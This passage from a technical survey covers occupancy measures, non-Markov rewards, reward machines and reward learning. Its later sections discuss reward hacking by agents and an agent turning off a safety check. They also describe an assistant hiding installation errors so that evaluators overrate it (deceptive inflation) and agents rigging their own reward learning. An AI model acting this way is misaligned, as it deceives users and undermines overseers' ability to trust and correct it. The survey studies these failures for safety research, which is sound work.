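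Suppose again that the two states are rooms and the agent is a guard. Room 1 now contains a key, which the guard picks up by staying there for one step. The true reward is 1 for every step the guard stays in room 2 with the key, and 0 otherwise. This reward is not Markov, because staying in room 2 is worth 1 or 0 depending on whether the guard picked up the key earlier.

For a stationary policy, μ still contains enough information to work out the return. The recovery formula gives the action probabilities in every state the agent visits, and together with the transition law these determine the probability of every possible run. Any objective that depends on the distribution of whole runs is therefore a function of μ, though usually not a linear one. If the guard leaves room 1 with probability p at each step and stays in room 2 once there, the return is

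p(1−p) / (2 + 2p)

This is 0 at S, where the guard has the key but never leaves, and 0 at M, where the guard leaves without it. At the midpoint between S and M, where p = 1/3, it is 1/12, so it is not linear in μ.

Some objectives are even discontinuous in p. The chance that the guard ever reaches room 2 is 0 at S but 1 for any p above 0, because the guard keeps trying forever.

Occupancy measures lose information about behaviour once policies may use time, memory or a coin toss at the start. The three behaviours from the section on cost limits share the occupancy measure (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0), so every Markov reward gives them equal returns, but other objectives distinguish between them. In the last row, G is the share of time spent staying in room 2 in a single run.

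| Objective | Toss once | Keep trying | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of ever reaching room 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Time on watch with the key | 0 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Average of G − G² | 1/8 | 3/20 | 3/16 |

### Order, risk and unused options

The objective in the key task depends on order. A designer might reward its two parts separately, giving 1 for staying in room 1 and 1 for staying in room 2. The guard then gets the most reward by never leaving room 1. If the designer rewards only staying in room 2, the guard goes straight there without the key. Every other Markov reward has the same problem, because each makes some deterministic stationary policy optimal, and all deterministic stationary policies score 0 on the true objective. The best stationary policy leaves room 1 with probability 0.41 and scores 0.086, about a third of the score from waiting.

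The last row of the table is an example of risk aversion. The function G − G² is concave, so a reliable result scores higher than a gamble with the same average. Economists usually model risk aversion by applying a concave function to the outcome. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward cannot do the same to the return. If γ is at least 1/2 and two Markov rewards rank all sequences of states and actions in the same order, their returns differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant.

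They were unsure whether the theorem needs the condition on γ, but some such condition is necessary. At γ = 0.1, rewards with values 0, 1 and 2 rank all sequences the same way as rewards with values 0, 1 and 3, even though neither return is a rescaled version of the other. The rankings match because the first step at which two sequences' rewards differ always decides the comparison.

The theorem also covers sequences that are impossible in a given environment. If the environment is a tree, so that the current state reveals the whole history, a reward at the end of each branch can express any attitude to risk. But the designer must know the environment in detail, and the reward may lead to different behaviour in other environments.

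Skalse and Abate also describe modal tasks, which depend on what is possible and not only on what happens. Their example is an instruction always to be able to return to the starting state. Suppose the guard follows M, moving to room 2 and staying there. The guard obeys the instruction if the door back to room 1 is open and breaks it if the door is locked. Because the guard never tries the door, μ and even the full trajectory distribution are the same in both cases, so neither can show whether the guard has obeyed. The polytope can show this because it no longer contains C when the door is locked.

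They formalise such tasks with a reward R(s,a,P) that takes the transition law P as an extra input. In any one environment, some ordinary Markov reward ranks policies the same way. If the door is locked, a designer could subtract 1 for leaving room 1, but the same penalty would needlessly keep the guard in room 1 when the door is open. They prove that no single Markov reward gives the right ranking in every environment, unless the dependence on P doesn't affect the ranking of policies.

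A designer who knows the environment can list the states with no way back and penalise them. Skalse and Abate reply that this is laborious and defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which should work in unknown environments. They see modal tasks as a way to make agents more robust. A simulation may underestimate risk, so an agent trained in one may be safer in the real world if it learns to avoid states close to danger as well as the dangerous states themselves.

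### The reward hypothesis

These examples seem to contradict the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which holds that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what a goal must satisfy for this to be true. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories and state five axioms:

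- Completeness: for any two distributions, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third distribution, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in value, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same transition t in front of A and B multiplies the difference in their values by some γ(t) between 0 and 1.

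The first four are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A preference satisfies them if and only if it ranks distributions by the expected value of some utility function u over histories. The designer can then set the reward for each transition to the resulting change in u. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but each may depend on everything that came before.

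The fifth axiom removes that dependence. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five if and only if a Markov reward r represents it, with

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

The discount γ(t) may vary with the transition, so the theorem allows more than the fixed γ used here.

The key task violates the fifth axiom. Without the key, going to room 2 to stand watch is worth nothing, and so is going to room 2 and coming straight back. If both plans start with an extra step of staying in room 1, the guard has the key, so standing watch is better. The difference in value between the plans was 0 without that step, and multiplying 0 by any γ(t) cannot give a positive number.

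The strongest case for Markov rewards starts with adding memory to the state. If a goal satisfies the first four axioms, a Markov reward can express it once the state includes the whole history. Often the state needs much less. In the key task, it only has to record whether the guard has the key. The designer may also see more than the agent, and Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to rewards that depend on the designer's observations. A designer who can see the key can give a reward that is Markov in this wider sense, although the guard still has to remember the key to act well.

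Bowling and colleagues use the axioms to diagnose two well-known counterexamples that Abel and colleagues published in 2021. In the first, an agent should take different actions in two states, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which state. This breaks the fifth axiom, and Abel and colleagues later repaired it by constructing a richer state. The second concerns a state the agent never reaches. It would arise for our guard if a designer accepted S only when the guard would also leave room 2 if ever placed there. Two policies that differ only in this way produce identical histories, so Bowling and colleagues don't count such preferences as goals. This convention is reasonable for judging outcomes, but it leaves out a designer's concern for how an agent would behave in an emergency that never happens.

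Adding memory cannot make a reward express a goal that breaks one of the first four axioms. For example, the limit of 1/4 on the cost of leaving room 1 breaks independence. S meets the limit and M does not, so S is better than M. Independence then requires a mixture of S with itself to be better than an equal mixture of M and S. But both mixtures meet the limit, and the mixture of M and S is better because its return is 1/4 rather than 0.

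Adding history to the state only partly solves the problem of a variance penalty. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty exceeds 2 per unit of variance, the best plan is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and fix it by adding the first reward to the state, which lets a stationary policy follow the best plan. But a variance penalty also violates independence, so even with the larger state, no Markov reward ranks every policy correctly.

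Completeness is also open to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a single reward can express only goals without incomparable or incommensurable values. Someone torn between justice and mercy may have no ranking of the two, which is different from ranking them equally. The paper recommends staying open to other languages for describing goals.

### Seventeen formalisms compared

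*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 formalisms for specifying objectives. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of stationary policies that the other can. The paper proves whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

Markov rewards are near the bottom. Five extensions or alternatives can each express a ranking that none of the other four can:

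| Formalism | What it scores | A limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Discounted rewards that depend on a finite memory | The score cannot jump when the policy changes slightly |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a run satisfies a logical formula | Each run counts as 0 or 1 |
| Limit average reward | Long-run average reward | Ignores any finite beginning |
| Regularised RL | Reward plus a function of the action probabilities | Has no memory of earlier events |
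| Outer nonlinear reward | A function of one expected return | Depends on only one return |

The chance of ever reaching room 2 illustrates the first limitation. A temporal logic formula can state this goal, but a reward machine cannot reproduce the jump at S. Conversely, temporal logic cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment, because they can receive only two different scores.

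Objectives defined as the expected value of an arbitrary function of the run are more expressive. They cover reward machines, temporal logic and limit averages, but not a goal such as making a particular run happen with probability at least 1/2, with no preference for higher probabilities. Functions of μ can express that goal, and they cover all five formalisms in the table. They are exactly as expressive as functions of the trajectory distribution, because two stationary policies have the same occupancy measure if and only if they have the same trajectory distribution.

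Rankings of occupancy measures are even more expressive, since they include lexicographic preferences that no numerical score can represent. However, arbitrary functions of the policy can distinguish policies that differ only in unvisited states, which these rankings cannot do, so neither class contains the other.

Occupancy measures rank this high only when policies are restricted to stationary ones. Subramani and colleagues chose this restriction because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce stationary policies. They note that if policies may depend on history, a reward machine can assign different values to two policies with the same μ. Rankings of occupancy measures then can't express every objective that reward machines can, although they were far more expressive than reward machines under the restriction. Functions of the trajectory distribution can still express all of these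 objectives.

Subramani and colleagues leave open whether rankings of occupancy measures would still cover temporal logic and limit averages. The two-state example shows they would not. Tossing once and waiting have the same μ, but tossing once reaches room 2 with probability 1/2, while waiting reaches it with probability 1. The expected long-run shares of time in room 2 are also 1/2 and 1. Changing the discount factor doesn't help, because a coin that selects M with probability γ makes the two occupancy measures equal again.

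A highly expressive formalism may not be practical. Some of the proofs require as many reward functions as there are transitions, or returns of unlimited precision, and Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms cannot be optimised in general. They also wonder how useful it is to go beyond objectives that are expected values of a function of the trajectory. In an environment with finitely many trajectories, any objective over trajectory distributions that cannot be expressed this way must violate the independence or continuity axiom.

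### Adding memory with a reward machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 as a compact way to give rewards a memory. A reward machine has a finite set of nodes, a starting node, a rule that picks the next node after each event, and a reward for each event at each node. The key task needs two nodes:

- No key: staying in room 1 leads to the other node. Nothing earns a reward.
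- Key: the machine stays at this node. Staying in room 2 earns 1.

As with the safety budget in the section on cost limits, adding the node to the state gives an ordinary MDP, here with four states, in which the reward is Markov. Each entry of the old occupancy measure splits in two. The 1/4 for staying in room 2, for example, becomes:

| Staying in room 2 | Toss once | Keep trying | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
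| Without the key | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| With the key | 0 | 1/12 | 1/4 |

Waiting is now a deterministic stationary policy under which the agent stays in room 1 when it lacks the key and leaves when it has the key. This policy is also optimal, since no policy can fetch the key and start the watch sooner.

The combined MDP has a larger state space, with one state for every combination of an original state and a node. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) gives the example of a patrol task in which a robot on a 4 × 4 grid has to visit four areas in order. The machine has four nodes, so the combined MDP has 64 states. A fixed order needs few nodes, because the machine only has to track the current stage. If the robot may visit the areas in any order, the machine has to record which ones are done, and the number of nodes doubles with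 each extra area. Twenty areas would need about a million nodes. Recording the whole history, as Mutti and colleagues did for single runs, enlarges the state space even more.

The larger occupancy measure separates only behaviours that differ in what the machine records. For example, the guard's machine doesn't record how many times the guard has tried the door, so an objective that depended on that number would need a machine with more nodes. More memory doesn't help with a modal task, because the missing information is about the environment.

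### Treating the objective as Markov anyway

Skalse and Abate point out that most reward-learning algorithms fit a Markov reward, so they are misspecified whenever the true objective is not Markov. In the key task, this misspecification undermines every method from the earlier sections.

The return-gap bound for imitation no longer holds. An imitator that tosses once matches the occupancy measure of a guard who waits, but its true return is 0 instead of 1/4, no matter how many demonstrations it has.

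Reward inference can fail just as badly. An observer who assumes a Markov reward must conclude that the waiting guard is indifferent between S and M, much like the observer who overlooked a cost limit. An agent that optimises the inferred reward may then follow either, and both score 0. The entropy model would instead attribute the mixture of staying and moving in room 1 to randomness, although the guard follows a fixed plan.

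STARC distances and the projected angle compare two tables of rewards over state-action pairs, but the true objective cannot be written as such a table. A designer can compute them in the four-state MDP, but only after identifying the key as the missing fact. An angle that bounds the error between two Markov rewards cannot be used to estimate the error from leaving out memory.

A penalty for departing from a trusted policy has the same gap if it measures the departure with μ. An agent that switched from waiting to tossing the coin once would incur no penalty but lose all of the true return. Comparing whole runs would reveal the change, because every run of the coin-tossing guard is a run of S or M, and the waiting guard never produces either.

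### Learning what to remember

If the designer doesn't know what the state should include, data may not reveal it. Suppose a company has records of a guard who always fetches the key before keeping watch in room 2. One candidate reward function rewards keeping watch there with or without the key, and the other rewards it only with the key. They agree on every recorded run, so more records of the same kind can't show which is right. An agent that learns the simpler reward will go straight to room 2 without the key, which is the kind of run that would have distinguished the two candidates.

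Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, prove a general version of this. They study models in which observations depend on history through a finite memory, and treat the reward as part of the observation. If two models agree on every history that the data-collecting policy can produce, no amount of data from that policy changes the odds between them.

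Visiting every memory state doesn't prevent this. In one of their examples, the first observation is a cue, left or right. One model stores the cue and shows it when the agent runs down a corridor, and the other has no memory. An agent that always waits reaches both states that record the cue, but it never runs, so it never sees a difference between the models.

Their algorithm runs two candidate models side by side and searches for a reachable combination of memory states where the models' predictions differ for an action the policy takes. It returns such a combination if one exists. Otherwise, the designer can repeat the search with other actions allowed to find an experiment that would distinguish the models. The algorithm agreed with a brute-force check on all 3,700 pairs tested, and certifying that two models were indistinguishable took 4.65 seconds for about a million combinations.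 Earlier guarantees for learning such models from recorded data assume that the data can distinguish them. This assumption failed in three of the four test environments, and the suggested experiment restored it each time. The designer still has to think of both candidates, because the algorithm cannot search for a kind of memory that nobody has proposed.

An expert's behaviour can contain information that recorded rewards lack. The waiting guard stays in room 1 at first and then leaves it, so something besides the room must have changed. Shehab and colleagues use this idea to learn a reward machine from an expert's policy without seeing the machine's rewards or nodes. If the expert acts differently in the same state after two histories, those histories must lead to different nodes. A solver looks for the smallest machine that satisfies these conditions, and a standard reward inference method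 then infers the rewards.

They prove that histories of length |S|·u² are enough, where u is an upper bound on the number of nodes. The proof runs the true and the learned machine side by side. A longer history must repeat some combination of state and nodes, and cutting out the loop leaves a shorter history with the same ending. The formula gives 256 steps for the patrol task, but six were enough in practice. The solver found six machines, which were all the true machine with its nodes renamed.

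The method worked less well on a task with a trap. A robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. After either success or failure, nothing the robot did made any difference, so it acted at random and its behaviour did not show which had happened. More than 1,000 machines with up to four nodes fitted the data. The smallest had three nodes, one fewer than the true machine. Preferring small machines is the observer's choice, as is preferring small rewards in ordinary inference.

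The reason for the memory can also remain unclear. A guard who wants only to reach room 2, but must keep the cost of every run within 1/4, would also wait one step. Removing the cost limit would distinguish the two explanations, because only the guard who needs the key would still wait.

Shehab and colleagues also assumed that the observer knows which features of a state can matter, such as the area a cell belongs to. In their follow-up, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), they dropped this assumption and learned the features together with the machine. The same history length is still enough, and the learner can need less data if it asks for extensions of particular histories. But the theory assumes that the learner knows the expert's exact action probabilities after each history, which in practice it must estimate from demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning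 with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025, first appeared in 2022) notes that several earlier methods that learn from observed rewards are fragile when those rewards are noisy. If the same history can produce different rewards, a learner may mistake the noise for a sign that it needs more memory.

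## Rewards learned from data, in language models and elsewhere

Even when the state records everything that matters, designers still have to supply the reward. They often fit it to data, such as people's ratings of an agent's behaviour or their choices between pairs of runs. If they fit the reward once and keep it fixed, they can use occupancy measures to see how its errors carry over from the training data to a new policy. But if the reward keeps changing in response to what the agent does, the return is no longer linear in the occupancy measure μ.

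### From training error to error under a new policy

Let μ_D(s,a) be the share of the training data on each state-action pair, and let e(s,a) be the learned reward minus the true one. The mean squared training error is E = Σ μ_D(s,a)e(s,a)². After optimisation, what matters is the average size of the error under the new policy's occupancy measure μ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the sum of the products of two lists of numbers is at most the product of the lists' lengths, connects the two:

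Σ μ|e| = Σ (√μ_D · |e|) · (μ/√μ_D) ≤ √(Σ μ_D e²) · √(Σ μ²/μ_D)

The last sum equals 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of μ from μ_D. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the policy puts more weight on pairs that are rare in the data. Therefore

average error ≤ √( E · (1 + χ²) )

and the learned and true returns of the new policy cannot differ by more than this.

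In the extreme case, all the error is on a single pair. Suppose that pair has a training weight of 0.001 and E is 0.01, so the root-mean-square error in training is only 0.1. The squared error on the pair is 0.01/0.001 = 10, so the error is 3.16. A policy that puts all its weight on that pair has 1 + χ² = 1,000, and the bound is √(0.01 × 1,000) = 3.16, which is exactly the error on that pair.

This can happen in the two-state example. Suppose the true reward is (0, 0, 1, 0) and the data come from an agent that nearly always leaves state 1 at once and then stays in state 2, with occupancy measure (0.001, 0.4995, 0.4995, 0). The learned reward (3.16, 0, 1, 0) has a mean squared error of 0.01 on these data and a correlation of 0.98 with the true reward. But S has a learned return of 3.16 and a true return of 0, so an agent that optimises the learned reward never leaves state 1. A random test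 set of 500 steps has a 61% chance of containing no example of the pair whose reward is wrong.

The polytope sometimes limits how large the average error can get. No policy can spend more than 1/3 of its time moving out of state 2, so the same error on that pair could raise the average error to at most 1.05. Pairs missing from the data have no such protection, because χ² is infinite for any policy that visits them.

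Laidlaw and colleagues use the same inequality to justify keeping an agent close to a trusted base policy. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits. If the mean squared error there is a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. They prove that the gain in true return over the base policy, in standard deviations of the true reward, is at least

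(1/r) · [ gain in proxy return − √( (1−r²) · χ² ) ]

where the proxy gain is in standard deviations of the proxy and χ² measures the divergence from the base policy. In the example this permits S a loss of 1.00 standard deviations, which is almost exactly what S loses. Subtracting a multiple of √χ² from the proxy return during training therefore guards against such losses.

### When the state is the whole text

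A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the state is the whole text so far and the action is the next token, then the state contains the history, and every reward that depends on history becomes Markov. No state can occur twice in a run, because the text only gets longer. If text s has t tokens after the prompt, its entry for next token a is

μ(s,a) = (1−γ)γᵗ · Pr(the text reaches s and continues with a)

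Dividing by (1−γ)γᵗ gives back the probability of the text, so the occupancy measure carries the same information as the distribution over whole texts.

This removes most of the difficulties of the previous section, as a full log of the guard's rooms and actions would. A limit on the share of runs whose cost exceeds a threshold, which did not fit into the linear programme for constrained MDPs, also becomes linear, because the cost of each complete text is either above the threshold or not.

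The designer can no longer pool evidence across situations. The original table for the two rooms has four entries, and every visit to room 2 adds evidence about the same two entries. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, and almost none of them appear in any data set. A reward model therefore has to score a new text by its resemblance to texts it was trained on. The neural network determines which texts resemble each other, and the occupancy measure contains no information about this.

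The error bound therefore loosens as texts get longer. Suppose the original model picks one of two words with equal probability at every step, and the trained model picks the first with probability 0.6. For a single word, 1 + χ² is 0.6²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5 = 1.04. The factors for each word multiply, so their product is about 50 for texts of 100 words and 2,550 for texts of 200. If the mean squared error of a reward for whole texts is 0.01, the bound on the average error rises from 0.10 for one word to 0.71 for 100 and 5.05 for 200.

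Pooling occurs again if the learned and true rewards both depend only on some feature of the text, because then only the distribution of that feature affects the average error. If only the last word matters, the factor stays at 1.04 for texts of any length. But someone has to know which features matter, and feature matching had the same problem in imitation.

### Single replies and long tasks

In RLHF, the usual safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the model it started from. KL is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for what the trained model writes. For single replies, μ is the probability of the prompt times that of the reply, as in Safe RLHF. Both models are given the same prompts, so the prompt's probability cancels from the ratio. A penalty that compares the two models' action probabilities is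 therefore identical to one that compares their occupancy measures, whether it uses KL, χ² or another function of the ratio.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for KL this also holds token by token, apart from a constant factor, because the log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Their proof assumes that each action has only one possible result. An agent that runs searches or programs gets results it cannot fully predict, but this alone need not make the two penalties differ. If the text records the results, their probabilities are the same under both models and cancel, as the prompt's did.

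The penalties differ when the state describes the world the agent acts on but not the wording of the transcript. Suppose an agent works on a program for 100 turns, and at any turn it can switch off a safety check for good. The original model does so with probability 0.1% per turn, and the trained model with probability 1%. The KL penalty for this change is only 0.014 per turn, but the chance that the check is off by the end rises from about 10% to 63%. If the original model also opens its messages with "OK" or "Sure" equally often, and the trained model always writes "Sure", that harmless change adds a penalty of 0.69 per turn, about 50 times as much. A penalty on how often the check is off would apply to the first change but not the second, provided the designer thought to include the check in the state.

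Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on single replies with Pythia-1.4B, a small language model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The proxy was a 70-million-parameter reward model trained on human-style preference data, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best weight for each kind of penalty.

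| Training | True reward | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no reinforcement learning | 16.37 | – |
| Proxy, no penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| Proxy with KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Some penalty is clearly necessary, since training without one lowered the score by more than seven points. It is much less clear which penalty is best. The scores for KL and χ² differ by 0.13, half the spread between KL runs. When another language model compared replies with those of the base model, it picked the χ² models' replies 52.8% of the time and the KL models' replies 51.5% of the time. The stronger argument for χ² is that its results were more consistent. Its five runs won between 52% and 54% of comparisons, while one KL run won only 12%.

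Two features of the experiment limit what a designer can learn from it. The best weights are those with the highest true reward, which a designer couldn't measure outside a benchmark. The "true" reward is also a learned model, and Laidlaw and colleagues left out the usual comparison with training on it because they found that enough optimisation could hack it as well.

The action and occupancy penalties coincide here, so the experiment cannot show which is better. In the same paper's simulation of insulin dosing, where small changes in dose add up over time, occupancy penalties improved on the base policy but none of the action penalties did. Laidlaw and colleagues predict a similar difference for language models that hold long conversations or use tools, but they did not test this.

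Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that such agents hack their rewards, though it focuses on other defences. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives agents multi-step tasks, such as processing data or reconstructing several files, and tests the effect of closing loopholes in the environment. Closing a loophole changes the occupancy polytope but not the reward. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes "tool-call hacking" by research agents, whose choice of searches influences the sources later used to compute the reward.

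*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) comes closest to a penalty on pooled outcomes. It replaces the token-by-token KL penalty with one on the distribution of replies in the reward model's compressed internal representation, which gives the language model more freedom to change its wording. Replies then count as similar if the reward model represents them similarly, so a difference that the representation omits may affect neither the reward nor the penalty.

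### When the evaluator sees only part of the state

The error bound compares the learned reward with the true one, but a designer can usually measure only how well the learned reward fits people's judgements. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who see only part of what happened. In its main example, an assistant that installs software can hide error messages from the user.

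Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 to the user, failure −8, and leaving the system alone 0. A user who sees neither new software nor an error message thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, so the user values this outcome at 0.1 × (−8) = −0.8.

| Behaviour | True value | Value as it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
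| Leave the system alone | 0 | −0.8 |
| Try, and show any error | −1 | −1 |
| Try, and hide any error | −1 | 2.6 |

Lang and colleagues prove that if the states determine the observations, RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the behaviour that looks best, which here is trying and hiding. The learned reward fits the user's judgements perfectly, so collecting more of them would not help.

They also show that if the best-looking policy is not truly optimal, it differs from a truly optimal one in at least one of two ways. In deceptive inflation, it makes the evaluator overestimate its results more, as the assistant does by hiding failures. In overjustification, it gives up some true reward so that the evaluator underestimates its results less, as an assistant does when it fills its output with needlessly detailed logs.

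An evaluator's judgement of a run can depend on everything the evaluator has seen, so it need not be a sum of per-step rewards. The expected return that RLHF optimises is then linear in the trajectory distribution but not necessarily in the occupancy measure μ. A Markov reward model fitted to such judgements has a second source of error, because it may be unable to represent their dependence on history.

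Knowing the evaluator's beliefs helps, but it is not always enough. In the example, raising the value of inaction by 1 and lowering the value of a hidden failure by 9 leaves every judgement unchanged, because 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. Lang and colleagues call the set of such undetectable changes the ambiguity, and show that it can be large enough to allow arbitrarily bad policies. In the example, the ambiguity disappears if the designer knows that a failure is equally bad whether or not the user sees it, because the user's judgements of visible errors then determine the value of hidden failures too. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows that the ambiguity depends on the model of the evaluator's beliefs but not on the true return, so a designer could work out what the feedback will leave undetermined before collecting any of it.

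If some ambiguity remains, Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case approach applies. They point out that a single reward chosen to minimize worst-case error may not be compatible with the feedback.

Sometimes the reward learner itself lacks information. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider a learner that sees a user's messages but not the user's goals or mood. Two conversations can end with the same message and still require different rewards, so a reward model that uses only the latest message is misspecified however much data it gets. They instead use a belief as the state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the whole history. The reward of an action is then its average over that belief.

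The learner has to compute these beliefs with an estimated model of the hidden dynamics, which introduces a new error at every step. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that if each step adds an error of at most c, the expected error after t steps is at most

c · (1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α)

where α is smaller the faster the hidden state forgets its past. At α = 0.9 the errors can add up to 10c. The result requires α to be below 1, which fails if some fact about the past persists for ever, as when a guard either has a key or does not. More comparisons reduce the sampling error in the learned reward, but not the part that comes from wrong beliefs.

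### Rewards that respond to the policy

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from its training data, because χ² grows. One remedy is to go on collecting data from the current policy and updating the reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a method called Cooper that trains the policy and the reward model together so that the policy cannot exploit a fixed one. The reward then depends on the policy, and the return becomes

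J(μ) = Σ μ(s,a) R_μ(s,a)

which is generally not linear in μ. In the convex MDPs of an earlier section the reward also moved with the policy, but there the designer chose the objective and derived each new reward from it. Here the rule by which the reward changes is a fact about the world or the learning process, and may be unknown.

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study the case where deploying a policy changes the environment, as when a recommender system alters what its users click on. One of their examples has a single state and two actions, a and b. If the policy takes a with probability θ, the rewards are 1/2 − 0.2θ for a and 1/2 + 0.2θ for b (with one choice of their constant). The return is then

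1/2 + 0.2θ − 0.4θ²

which is 0.5 when the agent always takes b, 0.3 when it always takes a, and highest, at 0.525, when θ = 1/4. With a fixed reward, some deterministic policy would have been optimal.

The best policy, θ = 1/4, is also unstable. Its rewards are 0.45 for a and 0.55 for b, so an agent that treats them as fixed switches to b. Both rewards then become 0.5, and the agent has no reason to change again. In Mandal and colleagues' terms, always taking b is performatively stable because it is optimal for the rewards it produces, while θ = 1/4 is performatively optimal. If a designer retrains an agent repeatedly and it stops changing, its policy is therefore stable but not necessarily the best one.

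The transition law may respond to the policy as well, in which case the polytope moves along with the reward. Mandal and colleagues prove that a stable policy exists if both respond smoothly. They also prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy of a modified problem, in which the agent pays a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared occupancies, provided that λ exceeds

12|S|^(3/2) · (2ε_r + 5|S|ε_p) / (1−γ)⁴

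where ε_r and ε_p measure how strongly the rewards and transition probabilities respond. For two states, γ = 1/2, ε_r = 0.1 and fixed transitions, λ would have to exceed about 109. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a penalty that heavy leaves them almost no influence on the policy. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, so retraining may converge with a much lighter penalty.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the approach to large state spaces but still looks for a stable policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the earlier methods all look for stable policies, which can be suboptimal, and seeks the optimal policy instead.

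### Agents that steer their own reward learning

An agent that learns its reward while acting can have a reason to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its reward. The child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor". Becoming a banker is worth 10 under the banker reward, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor reward, because success is easier to achieve in banking. Asking the mother subtracts 1 under either reward.

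| Action | Value under banker reward | Value under doctor reward | Reward the child adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor |

Asking the father is better by 1 under both rewards. But the child scores each action by the reward it will have adopted by the end, which gives 9 for asking the mother and 1 for asking the father, so it asks the mother. It loses 1 whichever reward is right, in order to end up with the reward that is easier to satisfy.

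Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the expected reward function that it learns. They prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its rewards would make the agent sacrifice value with certainty, as the child does. A stricter requirement is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the right reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent merely discovers. For instance, if both parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals the same fact.

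The difference between these two requirements matters. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each reward still has probability 1/2, so the process is not riggable, but the agent will swap them because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

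### Adding the learner to the state

The natural reply is to include what the agent has learned in the state, like the guard's key. Armstrong and colleagues do this on a grid with 12 locations. The agent may believe in the banker reward, believe in the doctor reward, or be undecided, so the enlarged MDP has 36 states. Its reward is Markov, and its return is linear in the occupancy measure over these states. Ordinary Q-learning can solve it.

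It does not stop the agent from influencing what it learns. In the table below, the correct reward is whatever the mother would answer. The standard agent optimises the reward it ends up believing is correct. The last column gives the results for a counterfactual agent, described after the table. Every step subtracts 0.1 from the reward.

| Parents' answers | Standard agent, by its own reward | Standard agent, by the correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
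|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the agent walks to the mother for an answer it already knows, because the reward changes only when it hears the answer. In the second, it avoids both parents, because staying undecided lets it count half the banker reward. In the third, it asks the father, who is nearer, although his answer is sometimes wrong.

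The larger occupancy measure does not show the problem either. Once the learner is part of the state, the child's choice reduces to a table with 9 for asking the mother and 1 for asking the father. A designer could have written the same table for a child who simply prefers to ask the mother. Armstrong and colleagues note that one cannot tell from the combined reward whether the learning process was riggable. To find out, the designer has to keep the original rewards separate and compare the policies under each.

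The number of states can also become very large. Three beliefs triple it, but the state of a neural reward model includes all its parameters. The 70-million-parameter model in the language-model experiment, stored at 16 bits per parameter, takes up more than a billion bits. The designer would also need to know how each new piece of feedback changes the parameters.

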